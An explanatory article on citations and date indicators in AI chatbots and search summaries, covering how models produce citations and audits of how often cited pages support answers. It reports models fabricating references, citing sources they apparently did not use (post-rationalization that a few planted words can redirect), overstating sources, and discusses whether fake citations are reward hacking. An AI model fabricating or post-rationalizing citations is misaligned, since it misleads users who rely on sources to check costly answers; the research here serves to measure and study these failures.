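# Citations and date markers as tools for checking AI answers when errors are costly

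## What are source and date indicators, and what does checking an answer involve?

Source and date indicators are the marks an AI system puts on an answer to show where a statement comes from and how recent the information is. Examples include a numbered link after a sentence, the date of a web page, and a notice that the system's information ends in a certain month. They are now common in chatbots such as ChatGPT and in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. A reader who doubts an answer can use them to check whether it is right.

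### Answers from training and answers from retrieval

These systems run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer by predicting text. Nothing in that procedure guarantees a true answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a leading model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

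Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues trace them partly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn almost nothing from a birthday that appears only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays there appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after its first stage of training. Later training ought to correct this, but most of the tests that developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score.

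A wrong date produced this way looks the same as a right one. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, cite older experiments in which people judged a statement more truthful when the typeface was easier to read. Chatbot prose is smooth whether or not it is accurate, and they argue that readers take the smoothness as a sign of quality. OpenAI similarly warns its users in *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that "confidence isn't reliability."

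A model answering from training alone can draw only on text from before its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. With retrieval, the system instead fetches documents when the user asks a question, and the model writes its answer from them. Google calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, in its guidance for website owners, and says its AI features draw on relevant, up-to-date pages from its search index and link to them.

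Users often cannot tell in advance whether an AI will search for an answer or rely on its training. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, Claude searches when a request concerns news, prices or organizations that may have changed, and answers directly on established facts, mathematics and basic coding. If a rule looks settled but changed last month, Claude could therefore answer from training and cite no source. Answers based on a search can also be wrong. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues covers models that search as well, and a system can also fetch the wrong page or misreport what a page says.

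### What users see

Source attribution means showing which document a statement is supposedly based on, with a link, a quotation or a named source. Each pointer from a statement to a document is a citation. Systems attach citations in different ways, and a model working without retrieval can produce a fabricated citation, which points to a document that does not exist.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, catalogued how nine AI systems displayed references in July 2025. All nine placed references inside the text. Six also used a sidebar, five a footer, and two a header. Five marked references with numbers, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over the mark. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), a study of four such displays, distinguishes visibility (whether the source details are on the screen) from accessibility (how close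 they are to the sentence they belong to). A hover preview has low visibility and high accessibility because the details appear beside the claim, but only when the reader points at the mark.

Citations rarely cover a whole answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping recommendations, examined 274 responses from Google's Gemini and found that passages with a citation made up a median of 39% of the text. The rest may be true, but readers have no cited source to check it against. The audit also found that AI Overviews listed an average of about seven pages in the source panel but only about six in the text, so some pages in the panel are not tied to any particular sentence.

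These displays also change without much notice. In August 2026, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable reported in *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* that ChatGPT's "Sources" button had sometimes moved into a three-dot menu.

A currency indicator is any sign of how up to date an answer is. The most familiar is the date a source was published or last updated. A retrieval date records when the system fetched the page, which may not have been recently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that some restricted workspaces use cached (stored) results instead of live searches. A cutoff note tells the reader how recent the model's training data is. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2023 for the much older Claude Opus 3, and warns that the models may lack accurate information about later events.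 A single month is less precise than it looks, because a model has both a training-data cutoff and a reliable-knowledge cutoff, which Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes.

AI search tools are less likely to show dates than links. In Anthropic's search tool, each search result has a field for the date of the last update, but the citation attached to a sentence contains only the web address, the title and up to 150 characters of quoted text. A developer who displays only the citation will therefore not show a date. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced hover previews for Google's AI features and gave the website's name and the page's title as examples of what they would show.

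### The steps of a check

Verification means checking a statement against a source. It involves several steps, and looking at them separately makes it easier to see where it goes wrong.

| Step | What the person does | Which indicator helps |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt the claim | Notices that it might be wrong and is worth checking | A missing citation; a cutoff note earlier than the events in question |
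| Open the source | Goes to the document | A working link |
| Find the passage | Locates the words that bear on the claim | A quotation; a link attached to one sentence and not to a whole paragraph |
| Judge support | Decides whether the passage bears the claim out | A quotation, though often the text around it matters too |
| Judge reliability | Decides whether the source deserves belief | The name of the site, author or publisher |
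| Judge currency | Decides whether the information still holds | A source date; better, the period to which the information applies |

Companies recommend some of these checks to users. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* advises people to open the cited source to see whether it supports the answer, check when it was published or updated, and prefer an authoritative source when accuracy matters. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises people to click the supporting links and compare more than one source, but doesn't mention dates.

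Support has the most exact definition of the six. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose that a cited passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would agree, with whatever level of confidence the checker has chosen, that "According to P, s". One of their examples is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives Harrison's date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The number 25 appears in the passage only as a day of the month, but the statement passes because a reader can work out his age from the dates. Judging support can therefore take more than matching words, and people may disagree about how much inference to allow.

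By design, the test does not measure whether a statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a false statement in an answer counts as supported even if the source is a bad website that makes the same false statement.

A source's reliability and currency can also differ. Ouyang and Narechania graded references with CRAAP, an information literacy checklist that separately scores currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose from 1 to 4. One social media post got 4 for currency and 1 for authority. References from the Chinese system Hunyuan-TurboS showed the opposite pattern, with the third-highest average for authority among the nine systems (3.02) and the lowest for currency (1.76).

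Indicators help most with the mechanical steps of opening the source and finding the passage. The judgments that follow depend more on the reader. Jaidka and Cai sort users separately by their ability and their motivation to verify an answer. A link to a clinical guideline is little help to a motivated patient who cannot interpret it, and a doctor in a hurry may never open it.

### A deadline from the wrong year

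Suppose that in late September 2026, a voter in a US state asks a chatbot for the last day to register for the November general election. The chatbot answers October 7 and gives a link. The voter has some doubt and opens it. The link leads to a real page from the state's election office, and no source is more authoritative on this point. A sentence near the top gives the deadline to register for the general election as October 7, which matches the answer exactly.

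Although five steps went well and the citation passes, the answer is still wrong because it fails on the date: the page is about the 2024 election. In this imaginary state, registration closes 29 days before election day, which was October 7 in 2024 but is October 5 in 2026. Someone who tries to register on October 6 will be a day late.

The test from Rashkin and colleagues, strictly applied, would catch this. They interpret every statement relative to a time, so "the deadline is October 7", read in September 2026, is a statement about the 2026 election, which the old page does not cover. But the voter has to supply the year, because neither the answer nor the sentence on the page includes it. Most people comparing the two sentences would see a match and stop there, which is a good reason to check separately whether the source is current.

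To be sure the deadline was current, the voter needed to know which election it applied to. A publication date of August 2024 would have been a good hint, but other dates might not have helped. If the chatbot had fetched the page that same morning, the retrieval date would have been correct but useless. A "last updated" date could have misled the voter if the office had redesigned its website over the summer and left the old text in place.

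Language models seem to need the same kind of help. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports a test on 50 cases in which newer information had overturned older evidence. Each model saw the same evidence with two different current dates, one when the evidence still held and one after it had lapsed. Changing only the date changed the answers only a little. When the evidence came with an explicit statement of when it applied, one large model, Qwen-72B, switched correctly in all 50 cases, and another, Llama-70B, did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Human readers could well behave differently.

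### Skepticism, verification and reliance

The voter in the example was suspicious and checked, but still ended up with the wrong date. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. It can be prompted by something in the response, such as an inconsistency, or by knowing that a type of content, such as medical guidance, is error-prone or risky. Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources. The review separates attempting verification from detecting the error, because a person can check and still miss it. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision, and it becomes overreliance when the response is wrong.

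Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose two more voters receive the same answer. The first suspects that it is wrong but has no time to check, and plans to register on October 6 anyway. This voter is skeptical of the answer but relies on it without verifying it. The second habitually ignores chatbots and registers the same afternoon, without relying on the answer or discovering anything wrong with it.

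Suppose researchers studied all three. A count of clicks on citations would record the original voter as a success for opening the source. A survey about doubt would pick up the voter with no time, whose doubt changed nothing. If the researchers counted met deadlines, the voter who ignores chatbots would do well, and they might credit the citation for an outcome it didn't affect. Each measurement would be accurate but would mislead anyone who used it to answer one of the other questions.

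Researchers have studied reliance more than verification or skepticism. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. They criticize the literature for often inferring a change in skepticism from a change in reliance, without observing it. They also cite an experiment in which an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements.

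Jaidka and Cai define trust as a willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's output without independent verification, which makes it an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. They cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds reported using AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Reported trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do with an answer.

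### When an error is costly

Most answers are not worth checking in six steps. Those that might be are high-stakes, meaning that an error would be costly, hard to reverse or harmful to someone else. Jaidka and Cai mention a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after acting on a chatbot's dietary suggestion. The voter's loss is smaller, but it can't be reversed because registration is closed by October 6. The stakes depend on what the person will do with the answer as much as on its subject. The same wrong deadline would do little harm to someone settling a bet.

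Errors that harm other people are a particular problem because the person who could check the answer is not the one harmed. Blanchard and colleagues list a Canadian child custody dispute in which a lawyer submitted citations that ChatGPT had fabricated. The court ordered the lawyer to pay costs and to audit all of the lawyer's files. They also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though a customer could in principle have found the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website.

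## How does a language model attach sources to its claims?

A language model can produce a citation in four main ways. It can recall a reference from training, retrieve documents and cite them while writing, write an answer and then search for support, or select passages and write only from those. The citations can look alike, but what they guarantee depends on how the model produced them.

| Method | When a document comes in | What the citation guarantees by itself |
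|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | Never | Nothing, not even that the document exists |
| Retrieve, then write | Before the answer | That the document exists, if software checks the pointer |
| Write, then search | After the answer | That the document exists, but not that it shaped the answer |
| Select, then write | Before each sentence | That the model had the passage in front of it when it wrote the sentence |

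### Recalling a reference from training

A model without retrieval writes a reference the same way it writes everything else, by predicting text. The usual format of authors, year, title, journal and pages is regular and easy to learn, but a paper's authors and first page number can't be worked out from its title. As with the birthdays in the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, a model gets these details right only if its training text repeated them often enough. In an example from the same paper, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

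The pieces of a fabricated reference are often real. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique. The model cited an article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, but some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal belong to separate real publications.

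Niimi collected 100 references from GPT-4.1, five on each of 20 topics in computer science, and checked them by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. References to more heavily cited papers were more accurate. Niimi used citation count as a stand-in for how often a reference appeared in the training text. Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. Papers relevant to a specialized claim are rarely cited that often, so someone checking such a claim can't count on the same accuracy.

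In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that was in none of four bibliographic indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B, and was 35.3% among the five models first released in 2026. These passages may be harder than most, since 50 of the 69 had been published with a fabricated reference. The models rarely repeated those fabrications and generally made up new ones.

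Even citations to real papers contained errors. When a response gave a genuine title and a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time. Typically the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented. Other responses attached the wrong identifier to a real title. One gave a cardiovascular study the identifier of an orthodontics paper, an error that a reader would catch by looking up the identifier but could miss by searching only for the title.

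Older figures are hard to compare with these because the tasks differed. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Those models were writing short literature reviews and could choose which papers to cite, while the models in the biomedical test had to fill a particular gap.

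A model could also admit that it had no reliable reference. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 52.1% of its responses, which partly explains its low fabrication rate. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and none of the other 24 models reached 3%.

Models may invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text. The others had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In the original set of twelve models, the effect of asking for citations on the fabrication rate differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two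 groups. Asking for an answer of similar length had a smaller effect, so length alone did not explain the increase in fabrication.

This fits the idea that training rewards the appearance of sourcing, but Naboulsi also expected post-training to raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. A model trained to follow instructions may simply supply citations when someone asks for them, whether or not it has any. Naboulsi's verdict on whether this is reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is meant to measure) is "possibly, but not proven."

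### Retrieving documents and then writing

With retrieval, a model does not have to produce the reference from memory. Two early examples are OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which searched the web through a text browser and collected quotations for its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), which backed its answers with passages quoted word for word.

Current products automate the whole sequence. In Google's search tool for developers, Gemini determines whether a search would improve the answer, writes one or more queries, processes the results, and returns an answer with in-text citations.

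OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* describes a method in which the developer gives each source a fixed identifier, such as "file1", and includes it with the text shown to the model. The model writes the identifier after the statement the source is meant to support, and software turns it into a link. The model never has to produce a title, author or web address from memory. It could still invent an identifier, which OpenAI's sample instructions forbid, but software can check each identifier against the list of retrieved sources and discard any that don't match.

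Retrieval largely removes fabricated citations, but it protects only the identifiers. If the model names a court case or a study in the sentence itself, the name may still come from training, and a working link beside it doesn't verify it.

A model can also cite a real page that does not support its claim, and checking identifiers doesn't catch this error. The model predicts the identifier just as it predicts the rest of its text, and nothing in the procedure requires it to compare the sentence with the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

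A model can also cite the right source but claim more than the source supports. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) note in *VeriTrail* that language models often add unsupported material even when told to stick to the source. The risk grows when a system works in stages, for example by summarizing chapters and then summarizing the summaries, because each stage can introduce an error that the next one repeats.

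How easily a reader can find such errors depends partly on how much text each citation points to. OpenAI's guide compares citing a whole document, a block of text and a range of lines. Citing a whole document is imprecise, and line ranges are harder for the model to get right, so the guide recommends blocks for most systems.

### Returning the exact passage

Web search tools and document tools can record different locations. OpenAI's web search returns the address and title of each cited page and the position in the answer where the model used it. Google's tool links segments of the answer to one or more web sources. A developer can use this information to show readers which words in the answer a citation covers, but not where to look on the cited page.

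Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature that identifies both the source and the passage within it. The feature works on documents supplied by the developer. Software first divides plain text and PDF documents into sentences. Claude's answer then points to one or more consecutive sentences, and the system copies the quotation from the document, so Claude cannot misquote it.

A May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Citations* called the pointers "guaranteed" to be valid. This means that the cited passage exists, in the stated location and with the quoted wording. Claude may still point to a genuine sentence that doesn't support the claim. The system also doesn't guarantee that every statement gets a citation, so Anthropic's current instructions to developers who extract facts from a document are to check that each fact has at least one.

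Developers can supply background information about a document in a separate field, which Claude reads but cannot cite. If the publication date appears only in that field, it can influence the answer without appearing in a quoted passage.

### Writing first and searching for support afterwards

A system can instead write the answer and then look for documents that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues describe a less obvious version, in which the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, and a separate search then finds documents to cite, which may not be the ones the model read. In either case, the citation cannot show where the answer came from, because the answer was written before the search for sources to cite.

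The search may well find a page that supports the statement even if the statement is false. A system that looks only for supporting pages can therefore cite a real source that supports a false statement.

Searching for sources afterwards is more useful if the answer can fail the check. VeriTrail, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, compares a finished answer with the material it was supposed to be based on. It splits the answer into separate claims, and splits those further where necessary. For example, "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" contains one claim about the purchases and another about the reason for them, and the source has to support both.

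VeriTrail then numbers the sentences in the source. A language model picks the numbers of any sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false, and the software discards numbers that do not exist. Next, a model judges the claim fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. For answers written in stages, VeriTrail works backwards through the intermediate summaries to find where an unsupported claim probably first appeared. In its developers' tests on book summaries and answers about news stories, it detected unsupported claims better than the methods they compared it with. The numbering guarantees that the sentences shown as evidence are real, but the verdict is a language model's judgment and can be wrong.

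### Selecting passages first

In the remaining approach, the system chooses which passages each sentence will cite, then writes the sentence from those passages alone. Wallat and colleagues mention this kind of planning as a way to get more fine-grained citations. The reader then knows at least that the model was working from the cited passage when it wrote the sentence.

The sentence may still overstate the passage or include a detail the model learned in training. The selected passage may also state a rule but omit an exception that appears two paragraphs later. A reader who sees only that passage would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

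Choosing documents in advance is a weaker version of this. Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents, first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations, followed by a version with them. Wallat and colleagues tested whether the model's citations reflected the documents it had used.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

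A page can support a statement even if the model didn't use the page to produce it. For example, the fact that Berlin is Germany's capital appears many times in a model's training data. Given a page that states this fact, the model may answer from training and cite the page because it matches the answer. The citation would still pass Rashkin and colleagues' test of support, which depends only on what the page says.

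Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalization when the model answers without regard to the documents and then finds one to cite. If the cited page supports the statement, a reader can't tell from the answer and the page whether the citation is faithful or post-rationalized.

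To test whether the model was choosing citations by matching words, the researchers altered the documents. Command R+ first answered real questions from Google users, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a few words that the model had attached a citation to, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for the same statement, they took this as a sign that it was matching words. This happened in 12% of cases when the altered document was random, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited, and 55% when the answer had cited it for something else.

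Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They subtracted the rate at which the model cited a passage without the planted words from the rate with them:

effect of planting = P(cite | words planted) − P(cite | no words planted)

In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

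Using relevant passages that the model had not cited, Khan and Bhuyan found an effect of 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. The control mattered most for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. By a loose count, the model cited 79% to 90% of these after the planting, but it had cited all of them before, so these percentages don't show that the planting had an effect. Counting only citations for the statement in question gives an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

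The rate was 57% in the original test and at most 14.8% in the new one. The control does not explain this difference, because its rate is zero by design for passages the model had not cited, which left nothing to subtract. The studies used different models and prompts, and Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

Neither result measures how often a model's everyday citations point to sources it did not use. A citation that stayed in place could still have been added after the model had settled on its claim, and one that moved might have been faithful before the researchers intervened. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the passage with the planted words could count as following instructions, since their prompt told the model to answer from the passages. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often that explanation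 fits. The experiments do show that a few matching words can be enough to redirect a citation, at least in these two models.

Training a model to give better answers does not seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents built on the same Qwen model, each trained further with rewards for correct final answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one did so slightly more often on web text. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them run their own searches, as they normally would.

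A valid citation does not by itself show that the model used the cited passage to write its answer, though developers sometimes describe citations that way. Anthropic (2025), for example, announced its citations feature as showing the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". Neither of these experiments included Claude, so they do not directly test that description.

For many checks, it is enough that the cited source supports the claim. A voter who finds the right deadline on the right election page doesn't need to know how the chatbot arrived at it. Whether the model actually used the source matters more when the reader cannot easily judge support, which is why Wallat and colleagues single out law and medicine. A doctor might assume from a citation to a guideline that the answer took the guideline's exceptions into account. If the model answered from training and then found a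 matching sentence, the exceptions may not have affected the answer. Dates can mislead in the same way, because an answer that cites a page from last week may rest on training data from last year.

### What gets a citation?

In many products, the language model itself places the citations, following the developer's instructions. OpenAI's sample instructions in *Citation Formatting* tell the model to cite only retrieved sources that directly support the text. Where sources disagree, it should cite the conflicting ones and describe the disagreement accurately. The guide also advises developers to specify when the model should not cite and what it should do when support is missing. Developers can adapt these instructions, and a model can fail to follow them. OpenAI also requires developers who display results from its web search to show the citations as prominent, clickable links.

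Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people to compare pairs of Wikipedia sentences and choose which one should have a citation. The sentences came from eight categories based on editors' complaints, such as vague wording, doubtful claims and unsourced medical statements. After removing faulty items, the researchers also gave the remaining 2,596 pairs to 11 language models.

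People chose medical statements for citation over every other category, by margins ranging from 57% against technical jargon to 76% against vague statements. The models matched people's choices only a little more often than the 50% expected by chance. DeepSeek did best at 62.7%, compared with 61.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 61.2% for GPT-5.

| Type of sentence | People chose it | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 70B |
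|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" by Wikipedia editors | 58.7% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 74.8% |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| Contains a person's name | 51.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 41.3% |

Ando and Harada take the models' preference for sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed" as a sign that the models learned it from Wikipedia in their training data. But all 11 models chose sentences with numbers, and sentences with names, less often than people did. GPT-5 and Claude came close to the human rate on numbers, while Mistral Small chose sentences with numbers only 48% of the time. A system with that tendency could leave a dose or a deadline without a source more often than its users would like.

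These are forced choices between two sentences, so they don't show how often a model would cite either one in a real answer. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often people agree with each other. If they often disagree, 62% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks. Ando and Harada also trained five of the models on some of the human choices. Agreement rose by about 9% to 12% in relative terms for three of them and fell slightly for the other two, including Llama 70B.

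Sometimes a model should say that it has no source. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer, and the original Qwen model did so on 17% to 37% of questions, depending on the dataset. Naboulsi also tried a prompt that allowed models to abstain, but they almost never did. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. It may be easier for a model to recognize that an answer is missing from five passages than that it never learned the answer.

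## How often do the cited pages support the answer?

In one 2026 audit of AI search, the cited pages did not support about 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews. In another from the same year, about 31% of the citations from ten language models distorted the pages they pointed to. Much of the difference between these figures comes from what the researchers counted and which questions they asked.

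### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations, so low recall leaves many statements without an adequate source to check. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they belong to. When it is low, many of the links a reader opens won't help.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about an imaginary bridge in four sentences and cites five pages.

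| Sentence in the answer | Pages cited | What the pages say |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A | It opened in 1931 and is the oldest in the county. |
| It is 412 meters long and carries 20,000 vehicles a day. | B and C | B gives the length, and C gives the traffic. |
| It closed for repairs in 2019. | D and E | D says workers repaired it in 2019 without closing it. E is about another bridge. |
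| It is the oldest bridge in the county. | None | |

The citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Pages A, B and C count as supporting citations, so precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. B and C each cover only half of their sentence, but they count because together they cover all of it. D supports part of its sentence, the repairs, but doesn't count because the sentence as a whole lacks support. The last sentence lowers recall because the answer doesn't cite anything for it, even though page A confirms it.

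An answer can score well on recall or precision and badly on the other. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give an answer high recall but very low precision. If an answer made ten statements and had only one citation, which supported its statement, it would have perfect precision but 10% recall.

These definitions come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators judged the systems' answers to 1,450 questions and found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. The answers that seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that some systems copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text. They also required a source for every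 statement about the world, including "The Pope is Catholic", so some recall failures would not bother a reader.

### Ten models and 761,495 citations

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called CITETRACE for a much larger audit, *Verified Misguidance*. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as programming, law, cooking and aviation. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they put every question to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The models received only the question's title and a short instruction to search and answer accurately, with no guidance on how to cite.

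The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers tried to download every cited page and succeeded for 63.2% of the citations. After they removed unusable items, such as fragments of code, 761,495 remained.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged each citation. It received a passage of up to two sentences and the text of the cited page, and chose one of five labels.

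| Label | Meaning | Share of citations | Counted as distortion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The answer is more certain or more general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page says the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The page has related material, but about something else | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated | The claim is nowhere on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

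"Fabricated" has an unusual meaning here. The page exists, unlike the source of a fabricated citation, but the claim isn't on it.

The paper's headline figure, that 30.6% of citations distort their sources, is the sum of the last two rows. Seo and colleagues leave out amplified and contradicted claims because the page at least contains the claim in some form, so a reader could check it. By that rule, citing page D in the bridge example would not count as a distortion, even though the page says the bridge did not close. Adding contradicted claims raises the figure to 31.7%, and adding amplified claims too raises it to 38.8%. For a reader who wants to know how often a citation fully supports the answer, the relevant figure is the remaining 61.2%.

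The audit also found that 27.1% of citations came from sources unsuited to the subject, rising to 38.3% in medicine, law and finance. The researchers scored suitability from 1 to 5 using a grid of ten subject areas and six types of publisher, and counted scores of 1 and 2 as failures. A forum gets 1 for medicine but 5 for programming, where developers test each other's solutions. Panels of specialists largely agreed with the grid. But the grid rates types of source rather than individual pages, so a hospital doctor's personal blog scores the same as a wellness influencer's.

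The models with the fewest distortions were often not the ones with the most suitable sources. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media, but 42.3% of its citations distorted the cited page. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest distortion rate, 12.3%, and took 32% of its citations from blogs and social media.

A right answer can also come with bad citations. All ten models reached the same conclusion when asked about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health without distorting its content. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations distorted the blogs' content.

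### From one citation to a whole response

A modest error rate per citation becomes a high rate per response because each response contains several citations. If each citation has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a response with *n* citations contains at least one wrong one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a distortion rate of 13.1% and averaged 12.7 citations per response. The formula gives 83% for those values, but the actual figure was 62.9%, probably because errors cluster in certain responses and the number of citations varies.

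| Model | Citations per response | Citations that distort | Responses with at least one distortion | Citations to unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 35.6% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 62.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 87.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 80.9% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 9.0 | 42.6% | 91.8% | 24.6% |

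The two Claude models were almost equally accurate per citation, but Sonnet's responses were far more likely to contain a distortion because they had more than twice as many citations. The per-response rate therefore makes a system look worse for citing more, even if the extra citations are just as accurate.

For the worst model Seo and colleagues tested, 96% of responses contained at least one misleading citation, though they report this as a share of users. The lowest figure was 71.3%, for Claude Haiku. These figures also count unsuitable sources and pages whose purpose clashes with the question, such as a promotional page cited for a plain fact. One bad citation among thirteen doesn't make an answer wrong, but a reader who opens one link at random has only a 1 in 13 chance of finding it.

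### One claim in nine

In November 2026, Petrova reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). They entered 55,393 trending US searches into Google over 40 days starting on March 13, 2026, using a fresh browser profile each time. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of the searches, or 13.7%.

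The researchers used Grok 4.1 Fast to split each overview into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. They could do this for 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear on any cited page, at least one cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. In 41.9% of the overviews, the cited pages supported every claim.

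An unsupported claim may still be true. One overview listed AXS, a ticketing site, as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but it could still have been selling tickets.

Some of the claims may have had support that the researchers couldn't see. They did not download pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check, because Google takes live temperatures and forecasts from a data feed, and the numbers on the cited page had changed by the time the researchers downloaded it, often hours or days later. Mostly for this reason, only 48% of claims in the climate category had support.

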